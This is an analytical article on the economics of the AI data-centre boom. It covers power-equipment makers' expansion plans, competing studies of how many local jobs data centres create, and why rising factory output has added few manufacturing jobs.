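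Turbine makers have also largely solved the coordination problem that OpenAI wants the government to solve for chips. Customers make down payments years ahead, and GE Vernova says these will pay for its expansion to 30 gigawatts. The turbines will bring in more work after they are installed, because a large one that runs constantly needs a major overhaul about every four years. Only 130 of GE Vernova's most advanced model were running in July, but 325 were installed or under contract, so the company expects to need some of its new capacity for servicing in the 2030s.

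Growing demand for electricity from data centres has not helped every maker of heavy equipment, however. GE Vernova's orders for wind equipment fell 40% in the second quarter, mainly because American developers bought fewer onshore turbines. The company blamed permitting delays and uncertainty about tariffs.

### Larger profits without new plants

Power-equipment makers have good reasons to expand slowly. Earlier booms left them with idle factories, and a turbine plant built to meet demand in 2030 might still need orders in 2045. An analyst on the July call said GE Vernova had previously described a rough rule that it might add capacity once its contracts exceeded about five years of output. June's contracts equalled 5.8 years of output at 20 gigawatts a year. At 30 gigawatts a year, even the 130 gigawatts forecast for December would equal only 4.3 years. By that rule, the latest plan may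 be the last large increase for some time unless orders keep growing. Strazik said he expected the industry's supply of large turbines to be well balanced with demand over the next five or six years.

A long queue also lets a manufacturer earn more from the factories it has. Suppose a company makes ten turbines a year at a cost of $90 million each and sells them for $100 million each, for an annual profit of $100 million. If it raises the price by 20% and its costs stay the same, its profit triples to $300 million. Manufacturing value added, measured in current dollars, also rises by $200 million, even though output, productive capacity and employment have not changed.

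Equipment makers' profits are rising, though their output is growing too. In the second quarter, GE Vernova's transformer and switchgear division raised its profit margin, before interest, tax and depreciation, by seven percentage points to 18.4%, which the company attributed to higher volume, productivity and prices. Siemens Energy reported deep losses only a few years ago, but it made a record €4.1 billion in its 2026 financial year and its workforce is growing, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

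Much of the money is going to shareholders. In the first half of 2026 GE Vernova paid them about $4 billion through dividends and share repurchases, and spent $1.4 billion on research and capital projects. In October it doubled its repurchase programme and agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes components for high-voltage grids (Phillips, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, 2026). The purchase adds no new factories. Siemens Energy has announced additional repurchases of up to €9 billion (Windkraft-Journal, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*, 2026), roughly ten times what it plans to invest in American manufacturing.

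These payments don't prove that the companies are underinvesting in their factories. GE Vernova planned to raise its combined research and capital spending by about 30% in 2026, and it had about $13 billion in cash at the end of June. It evidently has the money to build more plants but doubts that they would be profitable. A cheap government loan would do little to ease that doubt. A promise to buy surplus equipment, as Anthropic has proposed for transformers and circuit breakers, addresses it more directly.

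GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one type of switchgear in 2025 and planned to ship 10,500 in 2026, an increase of 17%. It added shifts, reorganised production and installed more robots at existing factories, including one in Pennsylvania. These changes raised manufacturing output sooner than a new building would have allowed.

The industry is also small compared with the data-centre boom that is raising demand for its products. GE Vernova currently sells about $300 million of electrical equipment for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity it supplies. At the $20 billion per gigawatt given in OpenAI's plan for five-gigawatt sites, GE Vernova's share of the cost would be about 1.5%. The company hopes new products will double or triple its sales per gigawatt, which would still leave its share below 5%. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy have together announced fewer than 5,000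 American jobs, or about one for every thousand needed to return factory employment to its 2000 level.

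## How many jobs data centres bring to the places that host them

A data centre usually brings its host county between a hundred and a few hundred lasting jobs, hardly any of them in manufacturing. Construction employs many more people, but only for a few years. Trade groups often claim that a single data centre supports thousands of jobs, and some economists have found gains nearly as large, but these figures probably include many jobs that would have existed anyway, in the same county or elsewhere.

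### Builders and operators

Meta broke ground on a campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, in 2017 and has invested more than $2.5 billion there. More than 1,300 people worked on the site at the peak of construction, and it now has more than 300 operating jobs, according to a caption in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, a magazine article by the economists Bahar and Wright. That is about $8 million of investment per permanent job. The figure is $10.8 million at TSMC's first three Arizona fabs and $0.7 million at Wistron's server plant in Texas.

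Skinner (2026) reports in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that a data centre that employs thousands of workers during construction may employ fewer than a tenth as many once it opens. Large hyperscale centres often have between a few dozen and a few hundred staff.

The newest AI campuses are much bigger. Writing for Oracle, Pitcock (2026) says in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that the company's sites typically employ more than a thousand people in operation, after thousands during construction. That is plausible for the very largest. The campus in Abilene, Texas, from which Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing power, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. At the staffing rates in OpenAI's plan for five-gigawatt sites, it would have about 960 permanent workers and an average of 3,400 builders during construction.

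Headcounts understate the importance of the operating jobs, which last longer than the construction jobs. If Abilene's builders worked for four years and its operators for twenty, construction would provide about 13,000 years of work and operation about 19,000. Little of the construction pay may reach the host county if the crews live elsewhere. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that developers in rural counties bring in many specialised services from outside. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) concludes that the usual way of developing data centres brings short-term construction work and public revenue but little lasting benefit to the local economy.

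### How projections reach thousands of jobs

One mid-sized data centre can support 5,200 jobs, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026). Totals of this size usually come from an input–output model, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. An analyst starts with the money a developer will spend in an area. The table then gives an estimate of what the developer's suppliers will buy from other local firms, what those firms will buy in turn, and how much all their workers will spend in local shops. Each round is smaller than the one before, because some of the money leaves the area. If people and businesses in the county spend a share r of every dollar they receive within the county, the rounds add up to:

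total local spending = initial local spending × 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose a developer spends $100 million in a county and r, the share of each dollar received that is spent again locally, is 0.3. Total local spending is then $143 million. If local firms need one worker for every $200,000 of sales, the projection is about 710 jobs. If r is 0.6, total spending rises to $250 million and the projection to 1,250 jobs. A full model makes this calculation for hundreds of industries at once, but its result depends just as heavily on how much money the analyst assumes will stay in the area.

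A more serious fault is that the model treats the supply of idle workers as unlimited. Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this amounts to assuming every opening at a data centre adds a job to the region. An electrician who leaves a hospital site to work at a data centre therefore counts as a new job. The model estimates gross jobs, the number of people the project will employ directly and indirectly. The net gain is that number minus the jobs lost elsewhere because of the project.

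Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, thinks a careful input–output study can estimate gross jobs quite well. He cites one from 2019 that projected only 154 construction jobs a year and 37 operating jobs for a data centre in Sarpy County.

Less careful estimates can be much higher. Business in Texas (2025), a site promoting investment in the state, reports about 48,000 direct jobs in Texan data centres in 2024 but more than 485,000 jobs supported by the industry in 2023, or about nine extra jobs for each direct one. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated that each new job in an industry that sells outside its area brings about 1.6 more in local services, and later work put the figure for high-tech jobs at around 2.5 (Bahar and Wright, 2026, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*). With a multiplier of 2.5, the Texas total would be about 168,000. Moretti's estimates leave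 out some suppliers, so the true total might be higher, but probably not three times higher.

Even the count of direct jobs overstates how many people work in data centres. The official industry category includes web hosting and data processing, so many of its workers are in ordinary offices. Employment in the category rose by more than 60% between 2016 and 2023, to roughly half a million nationwide, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025).

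### Comparing host counties with others

A causal study tries to estimate how many jobs a county would have had without its data centre. The simplest method is:

effect = job growth in host counties − job growth in comparison counties

If employment grows by 6% in counties that host data centres and by 4% in others, the estimated effect of data centres is 2 percentage points. That estimate is right only if the host counties would also have grown by 4% without them, which is doubtful because developers look for cheap land, plentiful power, fibre-optic cables and often a growing economy. If the host counties would have grown by 5.5% anyway, the true effect is only 0.5 points. In their magazine article, Bahar and Wright report that host counties were already growing faster than others before their data centres arrived, and that ignoring this would triple the apparent effect on jobs.

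Four research teams have tried to solve this problem. Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026) studied Texas in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*. The other three teams studied the whole country: Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Yue and Zeng (2026) in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, and Dany Bahar and Greg Wright in a May 2026 paper with the same title as the Texas study. Bahar and Wright have since revised their results in *New evidence on data center employment effects*.

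| Study | Data | Comparison | Main result for jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks and colleagues | 254 Texas counties, 2000–2024 | Texas counties without data centres | Negligible lasting gain |
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | 93 counties that got their first large data centre, 2003–2024 | Weighted averages of about 3,040 other counties | Private employment 4–5% higher after six years |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | About 1,500 data centres, 2003–2024 | Places with one of 52 cancelled projects | Roughly 100–200 more jobs in a typical county |
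| Alvarez and colleagues, May 2026 | About 3,130 counties, 1995–2020 | Counties whose geography and history made data centres less likely | Total employment 3.9% higher for each unit of data-centre growth |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties that got their first data centre | Similar counties without one | Total employment about 3.5% higher in the longer term |

### Why Bahar and Wright lowered their estimate

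In May 2026 Bahar and Wright estimated how large data centres affect local employment, using a method called synthetic control. They compared each host county with a weighted average of counties that had never had a large data centre, choosing weights (say, 60% one county and 40% another) that reproduced the host's past employment. They treated any gap after the data centre opened as its effect. In the median host county, the gap after six years was about 4,400 private-sector jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in information industries.

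One data centre could hardly have created 4,400 jobs. Bahar and Wright themselves say that a hyperscale campus typically has 50 to 200 operating staff, and with Moretti's high-tech multiplier even 200 staff would mean only 700 jobs in total. About half of the host counties later attracted more data centres, which may explain some of the difference. But part of it was probably growth that the developers had anticipated, since a twin with a similar past may not have had similar plans for a new airport or business park.

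The revised study therefore compares places where data centres opened with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. Developers chose both sets of places, so the two should have similar land, power and prospects. The sample of data centres is also about twice as large. Bahar and Wright find that employment in data processing rises by 56% over the first decade of operation and employment in telecommunications by 43%. They no longer report a 4–5% rise in total employment. Data processing is a small industry in most counties, so a large percentage rise can mean relatively few jobs, and a county with 200 data-processing workers would gain 112.

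The new estimate of 100–200 jobs is not directly comparable with the old estimate of 4,400 because it covers fewer industries. It leaves out builders, as well as people in shops and restaurants who serve the data centre's staff. The closest figure from May is the 500 jobs in information industries, and the new estimate is 60–80% lower than that.

Wages do not change in the revised results, whereas they rose by about 3% in the May paper. House prices rise by 2–5%, which benefits homeowners but leaves tenants slightly worse off if their rents follow house prices.

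Places with cancelled projects are a better comparison than ordinary counties, but there are only 52 such projects, and developers don't cancel at random. If they tend to cancel where the local economy is weakening, the comparison will overstate the benefits of the data centres that opened. If prosperous towns are more likely to drive developers away, it will understate them.

The type of data centre may matter too. Bahar and Wright find the telecommunications gain around hyperscale campuses, which need new fibre connections and network control centres, but not around colocation centres, whose owners rent space to other companies. Their earlier note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), found sizeable telecommunications gains around both, so the distinction is not yet well established.

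### What the Texas results rule out

The Texas studies may differ only slightly from Bahar and Wright's revised figures, even though they seem to contradict all of the findings above. Hicks's preliminary estimate was that each new data centre brought 153 more data-processing jobs to its county, which is within Bahar and Wright's range of 100–200, but the estimate was so imprecise that he treated it as zero. In a county with 50,000 workers, 150 jobs are only 0.3% of employment, and normal fluctuations can easily hide a change of that size. The Texas data make thousands of extra jobs per data centre unlikely, but they can't rule out 100–200.

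Hicks has a better argument that data centres displace other jobs. He found a lasting rise in employment in the narrow category that includes data centres, but none in the information sector as a whole, which suggests that other information businesses in the same counties were losing jobs. Nationally, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs since 2010, while telecommunications has lost 294,000. Some workers may be doing much the same work under a different industry code.

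The clearest gain Hicks found was in non-residential building, at about 195 jobs for each new data centre. The full study by Hicks and colleagues finds that the increase in construction is temporary, and that information and professional services grow only briefly before a data centre opens. It also finds that neither large nor small data centres attract clusters of high-tech employers, although an earlier column from the Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research had allowed a possible exception for large ones.

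### Predicting data centres from geography

Alvarez and colleagues deal with developers' choices in a different way. They look for an instrument, something that makes a county more likely to get data centres but has no other connection with its job growth. Theirs is a shift-share instrument, which multiplies a local characteristic from before the boom (the share) by the industry's growth somewhere else (the shift):

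predicted data-centre growth = local exposure × growth abroad

The first measure of exposure in their May 2026 paper is how close a county is to a junction in the long-distance fibre network. They multiply it by the growth of data-centre revenue in China. That growth reflects worldwide demand for computing and is unrelated to any one American county's prospects, but counties near a junction are better placed to meet the demand. The second measure is a county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980, which they multiply by data-centre growth outside the United States and China. They use the two products to predict each county's data-centre growth, so the prediction doesn't reflect developers' private knowledge of a county's prospects. They then test whether counties with higher predicted growth gained more jobs.

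Alvarez and colleagues measure data-centre growth by the logarithm of cumulative revenue, so one unit is roughly a 2.7-fold increase for a county that already had a substantial data-centre industry. Between 1995 and 2020, each unit raised total employment by 3.9% and data-processing employment by about 29%. It raised construction employment by about 60% over the period to 2005 but by only 7% over the period to 2020, as one would expect if most builders leave. Each unit also raised house prices by 18% of their 1995 level.

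The weak point is the 1980 college population. Educated cities have grown quickly since then for many reasons, including software, finance and medicine, which would have added jobs without any data centres. When the economists compare counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment falls to 2.6% and is no longer distinguishable from zero, and the construction effect almost vanishes. Another check, which separates counties that have ever had a data centre from those that haven't, implies that data centres raise total employment by about 19%, far too much for buildings with at most a few hundred staff each.

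In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both measures of exposure with new ones, one based on terrain that makes long fibre routes cheap to build and the other on places where a data centre can connect to the network. The new instrument does not predict how counties fared before the data-centre boom, which is reassuring, and they still find gains in total employment, construction and payroll. The estimated effect is therefore still positive, but the 3.9% figure came from the method they dropped.

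Their results on pay are closer to Bahar and Wright's than they look. In the May version, each unit of data-centre growth raised the total wages county residents reported on their tax returns by 5.9%. But it also raised the number of returns by 5.9%, so the average wage per return did not change.

### Cities gain more than rural counties

Yue and Zeng, business researchers at Georgia Tech, find that employment rises by 0.9% in the first three years after a county's first data centre opens, and by about 3.5% in the longer term. The gains are concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rises by 4.1%. In less populous counties the effects on jobs and wages are negligible, although Georgia Tech reports a small fall in unemployment. Cities already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, so more of the data centre's spending stays nearby.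 A rural data centre often has fewer than 100 permanent workers and buys much of what it needs from elsewhere.

In a metropolitan county with 200,000 jobs, the 4.1% urban gain would be 8,200 jobs, which is hard to believe as the effect of a single data centre. Some of these jobs come from later data centres, since Yue and Zeng find larger gains in counties that attracted several within five years. Others may reflect growth that would have happened anyway. Alvarez and colleagues criticise the study on this point, arguing that developers choose places with favourable conditions and expected growth.

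The difference between cities and rural areas is more credible than the estimated size of either effect, and it counts against advocates' promise that AI will revive poor regions. A struggling rural county may attract a data centre with cheap land, but it is also likely to lack the suppliers that would benefit.

An MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023 suggests a smaller effect. Local employment rises slowly, reaching about 2.74 extra jobs per megawatt of capacity after three to five years, according to *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026). At that rate, a 50-megawatt data centre would bring about 137 jobs. Most are in transport, warehousing and professional services. The study found little effect on shops and restaurants, which casts doubt on projections that rely heavily on workers spending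 their pay locally.

### Whether older data centres are a guide to AI campuses

All these studies rely mostly on data centres much smaller than the ones companies are building now. Alvarez and colleagues' May estimates end in 2020, the MIT data in 2023, and the Texas and Bahar and Wright data in 2024. Only data centres that opened by about 2014 had operated for a full decade by then, so the later years of Bahar and Wright's ten-year average describe the cloud industry before the AI boom. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most data centres have historically needed one or two megawatts or less, while developers generally request more than 100 megawatts for new projects, and nearly a gigawatt for some.

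If the old rate of 2.74 jobs per megawatt held at larger sites, the Abilene site would bring about 3,300 local jobs, and one of OpenAI's five-gigawatt sites would bring 13,700. The second figure is about a third of OpenAI's own estimate of 40,000, which may include construction workers.

But employment probably rises more slowly than capacity. A building that uses ten times as much electricity doesn't need ten times as many guards, and newer chips use more power in the same floor space. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group critical of data centres, calculates that Virginia added 2,148 data-processing jobs while its main utility connected 1,910 megawatts of data centres in 2023 and 2024. That is 1.12 jobs per megawatt, or about 1,300 jobs at a site the size of Abilene. The calculation has no comparison group and leaves out other industries, and some of the new buildings may not have finished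 hiring. The result is still fairly close to OpenAI's own assumption of 0.8 on-site workers per megawatt.

Remote training sites may also attract few other businesses. Hicks and colleagues suggest this is why technology clusters haven't formed around data centres in Texas. But a campus that takes many years to build might keep contractors busy long enough for them to open local offices and train local people. Existing data can't show whether this will happen, because hardly any campuses of that size had opened by 2024.

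### Local gains and national gains

An accurate estimate for a host county can still exaggerate the gain to the country. Suppose a new data centre and the businesses around it hire 1,000 people in County A. Of these, 800 leave jobs in neighbouring County B, where employers don't replace them, and the other 200 were out of work. Employment rises by 1,000 in County A but by only 200 nationally.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Change |
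|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 50,000 | 51,000 | +1,000 |
| County B | 50,000 | 49,200 | −800 |
| Both counties | 100,000 | 100,200 | +200 |

Suppose a data centre adds 1,000 jobs in County A but causes County B to lose 800, for a national gain of 200. Looking only at County A gives an estimate of 1,000 jobs, five times the national gain. Using County B as the comparison is even more misleading, because it adds B's loss to A's gain and gives an estimate of 1,800 jobs, nine times the national gain. County A's officials may reasonably care about their local gain, but Congress should care about the national total.

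The national gain is larger when more people are looking for work. If employers in County B filled 500 of their 800 vacancies with unemployed people, the national gain would rise from 200 jobs to 700. If everyone suitable already had a job, it could be close to zero. Specialised electricians are already scarce, so the construction phase is probably closer to the second case.

In their May paper, Bahar and Wright tested for this kind of displacement. Employment rose slightly in neighbouring counties and by 1.7% across whole commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people live and work. They concluded that host counties were not simply taking jobs from their neighbours. But these results came from the same method that produced the figure of 4,400 jobs, and the test would miss workers who came from another state.

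County studies can also miss jobs created elsewhere in the country, which makes such studies weak evidence about factory jobs. If a data centre in Texas buys switchgear from a factory in Pennsylvania, an estimate for the Texan county leaves out any new jobs at the factory. If the factory's county is in the comparison group, those jobs even make the data centre's measured effect smaller.

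## Whether more factory output means more factory jobs

American factory employment rose by about 104,000 in the year to November 2026, and AI demand probably explains part of the rise. But nearly all the growth in factory output since the start of 2025 has come from each worker producing more. At the latest rate of hiring, factory employment would take almost four decades to return to its 2000 level.

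### The arithmetic of output and jobs

Factory employment grows when output grows faster than output per worker:

employment growth ≈ output growth − growth in output per worker

Manufacturers employ 12.7 million people. If output grows by 3% a year and output per worker by 2%, they need about 1% more workers, or 127,000 in the first year. At that rate, it would take 31 years for employment to return to its 2000 level of about 17.3 million. By then manufacturers would be producing two and a half times as much as they do now.

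| Output growth | Growth in output per worker | Job growth | Jobs added in the first year | Years to reach 17.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2% | 254,000 | 16 |
| 3% | 2% | 1% | 127,000 | 31 |
| 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 102,000 | 39 |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 0 | Never |
| 3% | 4% | −1% | −127,000 | Never |

The third row is close to what happened in the latest year. Factory output rose by 2.2%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America's Manufacturing Recovery Is Uneven as Factory Construction Falls* (2026), which uses Federal Reserve data. Employment rose by 0.8%, so output per worker must have grown by about 1.4%. That is slower than the 2.1% rise in output per hour across all American businesses outside farming in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If factories had matched the 2.1% rate, the same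 growth in output would have created hardly any jobs.

### Factory employment in 2025 and 2026

Official figures in EPI's *Cumulative change in manufacturing employment since January 2025* show that manufacturers shed 93,000 jobs between January and December 2025, with losses in every month. By October 2026 they had regained them all, mostly since June. They added another 13,000 in November, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026) puts the total gain since the December low at 117,000. Factory employment is therefore only about 24,000 higher than in January 2025 and still some 200,000 below its post-pandemic peak of 12.9 million in 2023.

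In mid-2026, demand was recovering but many factories were still cutting staff. Manufacturing Dive reported that factory employment fell for the second month running in a June survey by the data company S&P Global. Outside the pandemic, job cuts were at their highest rate since 2009. Companies blamed high input prices, the war in the Middle East and tariffs, and doubted that the upturn in orders would last. A survey by the Institute for Supply Management, an association of corporate buyers, was slightly more encouraging. Its employment index was still shrinking, but there were now 1.8 positive comments about hiring for every negative one.

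The official count has risen quickly since then, although not everyone trusts it. Chinn points out that figures from ADP, a payroll processor, were essentially flat over the past eight months. The official count rose by about 100,000 in roughly the same period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its estimates when fuller records arrive, so some of the gain could still disappear.

*Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* (Chinn, 2026) reports that in November the Federal Reserve cut its estimate of the growth in factory output since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6%. Factory employment had grown by less than 0.1% by October, so almost all of the 2.6% growth came from higher output per worker.

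Many manufacturing employees don't work on a production line. Between 2015 and 2025 manufacturers cut 244,000 production jobs and added 358,000 in management, business and finance, according to International Business Times' *American Factories Are Hiring Again. But The Jobs They're Offering Are Changing* (2026). A Phoenix company that makes coatings for satellites planned to hire two or three people by the end of 2026, all with engineering degrees. A rise in manufacturing employment may therefore do little for the laid-off assembly workers politicians usually have in mind.

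### Which factories are hiring

The recovery is confined to a minority of industries. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, separated advanced manufacturing from the rest. His advanced group includes chemicals, machinery, electronics and transportation equipment, and has 38% of factory workers. Brown (2026), in *U.S. manufacturing's rebound is lopsided*, gives his results for the year to September 2026:

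| Group | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | +56,000 |
| All other manufacturing | −16,000 |
| Total | +40,000 |

Even in the larger industries, rising orders did not always lead to hiring. In September, five of the six largest industries reported more new orders, but only two of them, electronics and transportation equipment, reported more employees.

A more detailed official count, which ends in December 2025, shows job gains in electrical equipment and aircraft. EIG's *The big exceptions to the American manufacturing jobs decline* finds that the broad industries containing them were the only two to gain jobs both during 2025 and over the whole period from the 2023 peak to the end of 2025. Electrical equipment and component makers employed 9.1% more people than in 2019, and transportation equipment makers 5.8% more, while the rest of manufacturing employed 2.9% fewer.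 Cooling equipment and structural metals, two narrower industries that supply data centres, also grew.

Chip making has so far been a disappointment for jobs. Employment in computers and electronics, the broad industry that includes chips, fell by 18,100 in the year to March 2026 (Sahota, *U.S. Electronics Manufacturing Sheds Nearly 20,000 Jobs Despite Billions in Spending*). Makers of semiconductors and other components employed 369,600 people in November 2025 and 367,500 in February 2026, before seasonal adjustment (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *All Employees, Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing*, 2026). New fabs take years to build and staff, which may explain some of this. Chris Bangert-Drowns, a researcher at the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, suggested to Instrumental that automation may be another reason, because productivity in the industry has risen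 while employment has fallen. The industry did add 3,000 jobs in November 2026, the most recent month, while machinery and primary metals added 2,000 each.

### AI, tariffs or an ordinary recovery

D'Abrosca (2026) reports in *Key American industry seeing blue-collar jobs boom* that the White House Council of Economic Advisers attributed 72,000 new factory jobs in 2026 to tariffs and the return of production from abroad. Lincicome (2026) argues in *American Manufacturing Is Surging*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that factories are doing well despite the tariffs.

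Factory employment kept falling for eight months after the main tariffs of April 2025, which makes it harder for the White House to credit tariffs for the hiring. Companies need time to build plants, so the benefit could be delayed. But tariffs don't explain the pattern across industries very well either. AI-related goods faced much lower tariffs than other goods in 2025, according to Waugh's figures, yet much of the hiring is in industries that make them. EIG also finds that imports of electrical equipment did not fall in 2025, although a fall would be expected if tariffs had moved orders to American factories. Tariffs on metals raised those factories' costs.

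In an ordinary recovery, hiring would probably have spread to more industries. Levanon concludes that the industries now hiring either make equipment for AI and energy projects or benefit most from companies bringing production home, and he doesn't expect the others to start hiring soon.

AI demand is large enough to have caused the past year's rise in factory employment. American manufacturing produces about $3 trillion of value added a year, or roughly $236,000 per worker. If companies spent $200 billion more on American data centres than in the previous year, and 16 cents of each dollar paid for the domestic part of the equipment, as in the earlier example, spending on that part would rise by $32 billion. That equals the output of about 135,000 average factory workers, more than the whole gain in employment.

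Actual hiring is likely to be much lower, because some of that money pays for higher prices. EIG looked at the industries and government bodies, including data centres and software companies, that most increased their demand for electrical equipment and components. Between 2019 and 2024, their spending on these goods rose by 51.9% but the amount they bought rose by only 15.4%, so prices must have risen by about 32%.

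Levanon's 56,000 is a better starting point for an estimate, though not all of those jobs are due to AI. Aircraft makers are hiring because airlines have ordered a record number of planes, and some electrical jobs depend on cars. North Carolina's commerce department reports that the state's electrical industry added 2,800 jobs in 2025, but that industry includes a large Toyota battery plant. AI has probably added tens of thousands of factory jobs in the past year, which is well under 1% of factory employment.

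### Why factory jobs declined

Economists disagree about how much automation, Chinese imports and changes in demand each contributed to the long decline in factory work. The number of jobs an AI boom could bring back depends on which of these mattered most. Moving production home could reverse much of the loss if imports were mainly responsible, but new orders will only slow the decline if factories need fewer workers to make the goods that people want.

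Robert Lawrence, a trade economist at Harvard, emphasises productivity and demand. Factories have usually raised output per worker faster than restaurants, schools or hospitals have, so goods have become cheaper relative to services. Households buy somewhat more goods as a result, but they spend most of what they save on services. If factories become 3% more productive each year and people buy only 2% more goods, factory employment falls by about 1% a year, even if trade is balanced. Manufacturing's share of employment has also fallen in Germany and Japan, which for decades exported far more manufactured goods than they imported, so trade deficits can't fully explain the American decline.

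Dani Rodrik, one of the three economists who reviewed the evidence on industrial policy, also thinks manufacturing can no longer employ a large share of workers. *A U.S. manufacturing renaissance won't create many good jobs* (Ma, 2024) reports a similar argument from a Harvard economist, who cites Germany, South Korea and China. Chinese factories have most of the world's orders for many products. If they can't keep raising their share of employment, American factories are unlikely to.

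This account explains the timing less well. Manufacturing's share of employment has been shrinking since the 1950s, but the number of factory workers stayed at around 17 million through the 1990s, then fell by nearly six million in ten years. Automation and consumer tastes don't usually change that suddenly, but trade did, because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and its exports soared. David Autor, Gordon Hanson and several colleagues compared American industries and regions that faced a lot of new Chinese competition with those that faced little. They attributed the loss of about a million factory jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers, to Chinese imports. That is only about a sixth of the total decline. The recession of 2007–09 accounts for some of the rest.

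The industries that supply AI were among the hardest hit by Chinese competition. EIG cites a 2019 study by Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, which found that computers, electronics and electrical equipment suffered a quarter of the resulting factory job losses. Electrical-equipment makers are now hiring again, which suggests that strong enough demand can partly reverse such losses.

The evidence that automation eliminated factory jobs also depends on how statisticians measure output. Susan Houseman, a labour economist, showed that computers and electronics accounted for most of the growth in manufacturing output in the decades before the financial crisis. Statisticians count a faster chip as more output than a slower one, even if the factory makes the same number of chips with the same workers. Output in most other industries grew slowly, so rapid automation across all of manufacturing can't explain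 the lost jobs. The same method could overstate an AI-led revival. When TSMC's Arizona plants move to a newer generation of accelerators, measured output per worker could jump even if the number of workers and chips stays the same.

### AI and robots inside the factory

Some advocates expect AI to revive American manufacturing by lowering its costs. American wages are much higher than Chinese or Mexican ones, but wages matter less if a factory needs few workers. The newsletter *Moving Fast And Making Things* argues that AI and robotics will drive a manufacturing revival. The software company Palantir has advertised at Detroit's airport that it is "reindustrializing" American manufacturing, beside pictures of robots building cars. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, takes the advertisement to mean that the return of manufacturing is about efficiency and national autonomy and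 is "not a jobs program."

Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people to make 100,000 pumps a year, and robots reduce the number of workers it needs for that output by 40%, to 600. To keep all 1,000, it would have to sell about 167,000 pumps a year. If wages were a quarter of its costs, the robots would cut the cost of each pump by 10%, or less after paying for the robots. A 10% price cut might raise one factory's sales by two-thirds if it took customers from its rivals, but total pump sales worldwide would not rise by that much.

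Studies of companies that bought robots find that they hire more workers but need less labour for each unit of output. In Spain, Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that robots raised a manufacturer's output by 20–25% within four years and its employment by about 10%, so the labour needed for each unit fell by roughly a tenth. Manufacturers that didn't buy robots lost many jobs.

Gains at one company can come with losses for a whole region or country. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American areas whose industries adopted many robots between 1990 and 2007 with areas whose industries adopted few. They estimated that each robot reduced national employment by about 3.3 workers, after allowing for the benefits of cheaper goods. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, but that new service jobs made up for them.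 Those service jobs don't count towards reindustrialisation if it is measured by factory employment.

There is less evidence on AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, using Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, found that companies usually became less productive just after adopting AI, because they had to reorganise their work around it. Early adopters later grew faster than other companies in both output and employment. These surveys predate today's AI systems, which can do far more of the work of planners and engineers. They might therefore reduce the number of office jobs, which manufacturers have been adding, as well as production jobs.

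Automation displaces fewer people where manufacturers can't find enough workers. In *The US is Already a Manufacturing Powerhouse*, Yoskovitz describes creating factory jobs as a challenge in itself. He runs Augury, which sells AI to factories, so he has an interest in saying this. But GE Vernova, which has more orders than it can fill, has been installing robots and hiring at the same time.

### Plants that would otherwise be abroad

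Supporters of automated factories reply that a plant with few workers still employs more Americans than a plant in another country. If a Mexican factory with 1,000 workers closes and a highly automated one with 400 opens in Ohio, the world loses 600 factory jobs but the United States gains 400. The Spanish results support this argument when a company's rivals are foreign, since most of the jobs lost at those rivals would be abroad. The argument fails if the new plant takes its customers from an older one in Michigan.

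Even companies that Palantir presents as the future of manufacturing need people. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and appears in the advertisement, is building a five-million-square-foot factory near Columbus, Ohio, and expects it to create about 4,000 jobs. That is one worker per 1,250 square feet, compared with about one per 500 at General Motors' Lordstown plant at its peak, though the comparison is loose because cars and drones are different products.

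The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, adds that factory jobs still pay more than other jobs on average and are more likely to be unionised, though it concedes that the pay advantage has shrunk. It also estimates that a manufacturing job supports four times as many other jobs as a job in another sector does. Like the projections for data centres, such multipliers usually count people who would have been working anyway. Still, factories buy more parts and materials than most service businesses, so the difference between sectors is probably real even if the factor of four is too high.

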